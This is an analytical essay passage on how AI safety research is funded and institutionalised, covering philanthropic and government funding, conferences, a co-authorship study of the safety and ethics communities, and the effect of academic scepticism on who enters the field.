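Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the funder calls "navigating transformative AI", according to a 2025 article in Transformer, or at least $100 million a year. The recipients include universities, nonprofits and individuals, and some of the money pays for training rather than research.

AI companies do not publish comparable accounts of what they spend on safety, and their promises are a poor substitute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent systems, but it dissolved the responsible team less than a year later. Even honest accounts would depend on how companies defined safety spending, because training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

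Governments arrived later:

- In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid part of the cost.
- Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years.
- The British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The Canadian institute, Amazon, Anthropic and several charities were among its partners.

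Nobody can say with confidence what share of total funding governments, donors and companies each provide, because donors and companies contribute to government programmes and companies do not report their own spending. Philanthropy probably still matters most for technical research outside the companies. The Canadian institute's budget averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone spends.

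Donors who care about AI risk let the field bypass ordinary grant panels. Transformer describes American federal agencies as having limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to private donors. A panel has to compare a safety proposal with good proposals on familiar subjects, and even a fair panel may choose one of those, whereas a donor who has already decided that the problem matters only has to choose among safety proposals.

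Effective altruists dominate the funding of AI safety, which gives critics a reason for distrust. They fund only a small part of global health work, so a malaria researcher they turn down can try many other funders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how close the ties between researchers, funders and AI companies can be. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and related organisations. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano later became head of safety at the American government's AI institute, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

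Transformer concluded from its interviews that people generally handle these ties in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Saphra compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A sceptic can reasonably suspect that donors who fear extinction will pay for research on extinction and that their grantees will hesitate to call the danger small. This suspicion is about which questions get asked and how people interpret the answers.

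Relying on a few donors is also risky. The FTX Future Fund became a major donor to work on existential risk in 2022, then collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Some researchers lost grants they were counting on. The collapse had nothing to do with the quality of their work, so it resembles the budget differences that Myers used. An economist could compare people who had already received their money with similar people who never did, to see how many in each group still work on AI safety. A small difference would mean that the field depends less on its donors than both critics and supporters assume.

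### Conferences, journals and government institutes

Since 2021, AI safety has gained its own conference, which the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has held twice. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, had a special track on alignment in 2025. A separate track makes alignment papers more likely to reach reviewers who know the subject, but it may also mean that other researchers at the conference don't have to form an opinion on alignment.

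*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, has the best figures on publication. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified 6,442 of them, or 6.3%, as research on AI safety or AI ethics. The annual total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Their figure of 1,275 for 2025 leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings had not yet appeared. The large conferences also grew, so part of the increase reflects the growth of the discipline as a whole. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or security, so the 6.3% is higher than it would be for general conferences alone.

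General science journals have also covered the subject. In 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It was a policy article, so its publication is evidence that the editors thought the argument worth considering, but not that referees had verified a scientific result.

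Governments have provided the field with offices and staff. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test advanced models after dropping "safety" from their names. An institute's existence is therefore better evidence that officials find some of the work useful than that they accept the field's central claim.

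### The gap between safety and ethics

Some critics want institutions to take AI's dangers seriously but object to the research those institutions fund. In a 2023 Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. This approach studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Nelson had led the White House office that produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

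Their objection is reasonable even if alignment research succeeds. If researchers learn to build a system that does exactly what its owner intends, somebody still has to decide who may own it, what they may use it for and who can stop them. An alignment researcher can reply that those decisions won't matter much if nobody can control the system. Both could be right, and then a funder has to decide how to divide the money.

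A department that agreed with Lazar and Nelson might hire a sociologist for its new post. An observer who counted only technical posts would then mistake that hire for scepticism about the danger.

Roytburg and Miller describe a stronger version of the objection, the familiar charge that worry about unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI systems already harm. Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. At the twelve conferences, 2,874 papers were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, so safety has not crowded ethics out of these venues. But these counts don't measure funding, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if donors had never taken an interest in extinction risk.

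To find out how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are, Roytburg and Miller sorted papers using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant matches. Only 609 papers used terms from both lists. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. The network doesn't include citations, so it cannot show whether the two communities read each other's work.

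Within this network, 83.1% of links join two people from the same community. If people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, because the groups are of similar size. A few well-connected people account for many of the links between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most links, the share of links within the same community rose to 90.7%.

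The 83.1% may still exaggerate the separation. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51%) had used terms from both lists across their papers, but the calculation seems to have left them out or assigned them to one side. In the network, 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with one another, as are 68.2% of ethics researchers' links. If there are only two groups, these shares imply about 36 links across the divide and 77 between ethics researchers for every 100 between safety researchers. That puts 177 of 213 links within a community, or 83.1%, which matches the published total exactly. A network that placed half its regular authors between the two groups would look much less divided.

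People who study different subjects tend to write with different co-authors. Computer vision and speech researchers might work together just as rarely, without anybody suspecting hostility. Comparing a few such pairs of fields would show how much of the co-authorship gap needs an explanation beyond the difference in subject.

### What scepticism caused

For years many academics dismissed AI safety, and few of them worked on it. The dismissals may have kept people out, since some of Hobbhahn's colleagues in Tübingen feared for their careers. But their effect is hard to separate from other causes, because academic opinion softened at about the same time as AI models improved, companies raised pay and the cost of computing soared, and each of these also affects who joins the field.

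Better models would have attracted people to the field even if no sceptic had changed their mind, because students could experiment on them and companies had to worry about them as products. The growth since 2022 therefore cannot all be attributed to weaker scepticism.

Low pay and limited computing hold back university research. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. These constraints could leave a university short of safety researchers even if all its professors were convinced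 of the danger, so scepticism does not explain the whole shortage.

Theoretical alignment research needs very little computing power. If computing costs were the main obstacle for academics, they should have taken up this part of the field first. They mostly did not, so something else must have kept them away. It could have been scepticism, but it could equally have been the lack of standard methods and suitable journals, or a considered judgement that the theory would not help.

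None of the studies in this section measures scepticism. Hill and colleagues measured what happens to scientists who change subject, and Myers measured what it takes to get them to change, but a scientist may stay put because she doubts the new subject or because she likes the old one. Azoulay and colleagues came closest by inferring that outsiders were deferring to a star, but they did not know what the stars thought of the outsiders' ideas. The decline of British AI after the Lighthill report is also hard to attribute to scepticism, because the field was failing to deliver what its supporters had promised. No study appears to have separated the effect of scepticism on AI safety from the effects of better models, industry salaries and computing costs.

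Such a study would be possible because Bengio and some less famous professors have publicly changed their positions, on dates a researcher could look up. The researcher could match each of them with a supervisor of similar standing and specialism who remained sceptical, and count how many of each supervisor's students wrote about safety before and after the change. Both groups of students would have seen the same new models and job offers, so those influences would largely cancel out.

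Some bias would remain, because students who already cared about safety might persuade their supervisor, as Krueger tried to do, or choose a supervisor who had just announced an interest in it. The researcher could reduce this bias by counting only students who had joined the group, and had not yet written about safety, when the supervisor changed position. Even so, the study would measure only the effect of a supervisor's scepticism, and not the effect of sceptical hiring committees, which students with enthusiastic supervisors can still face later.
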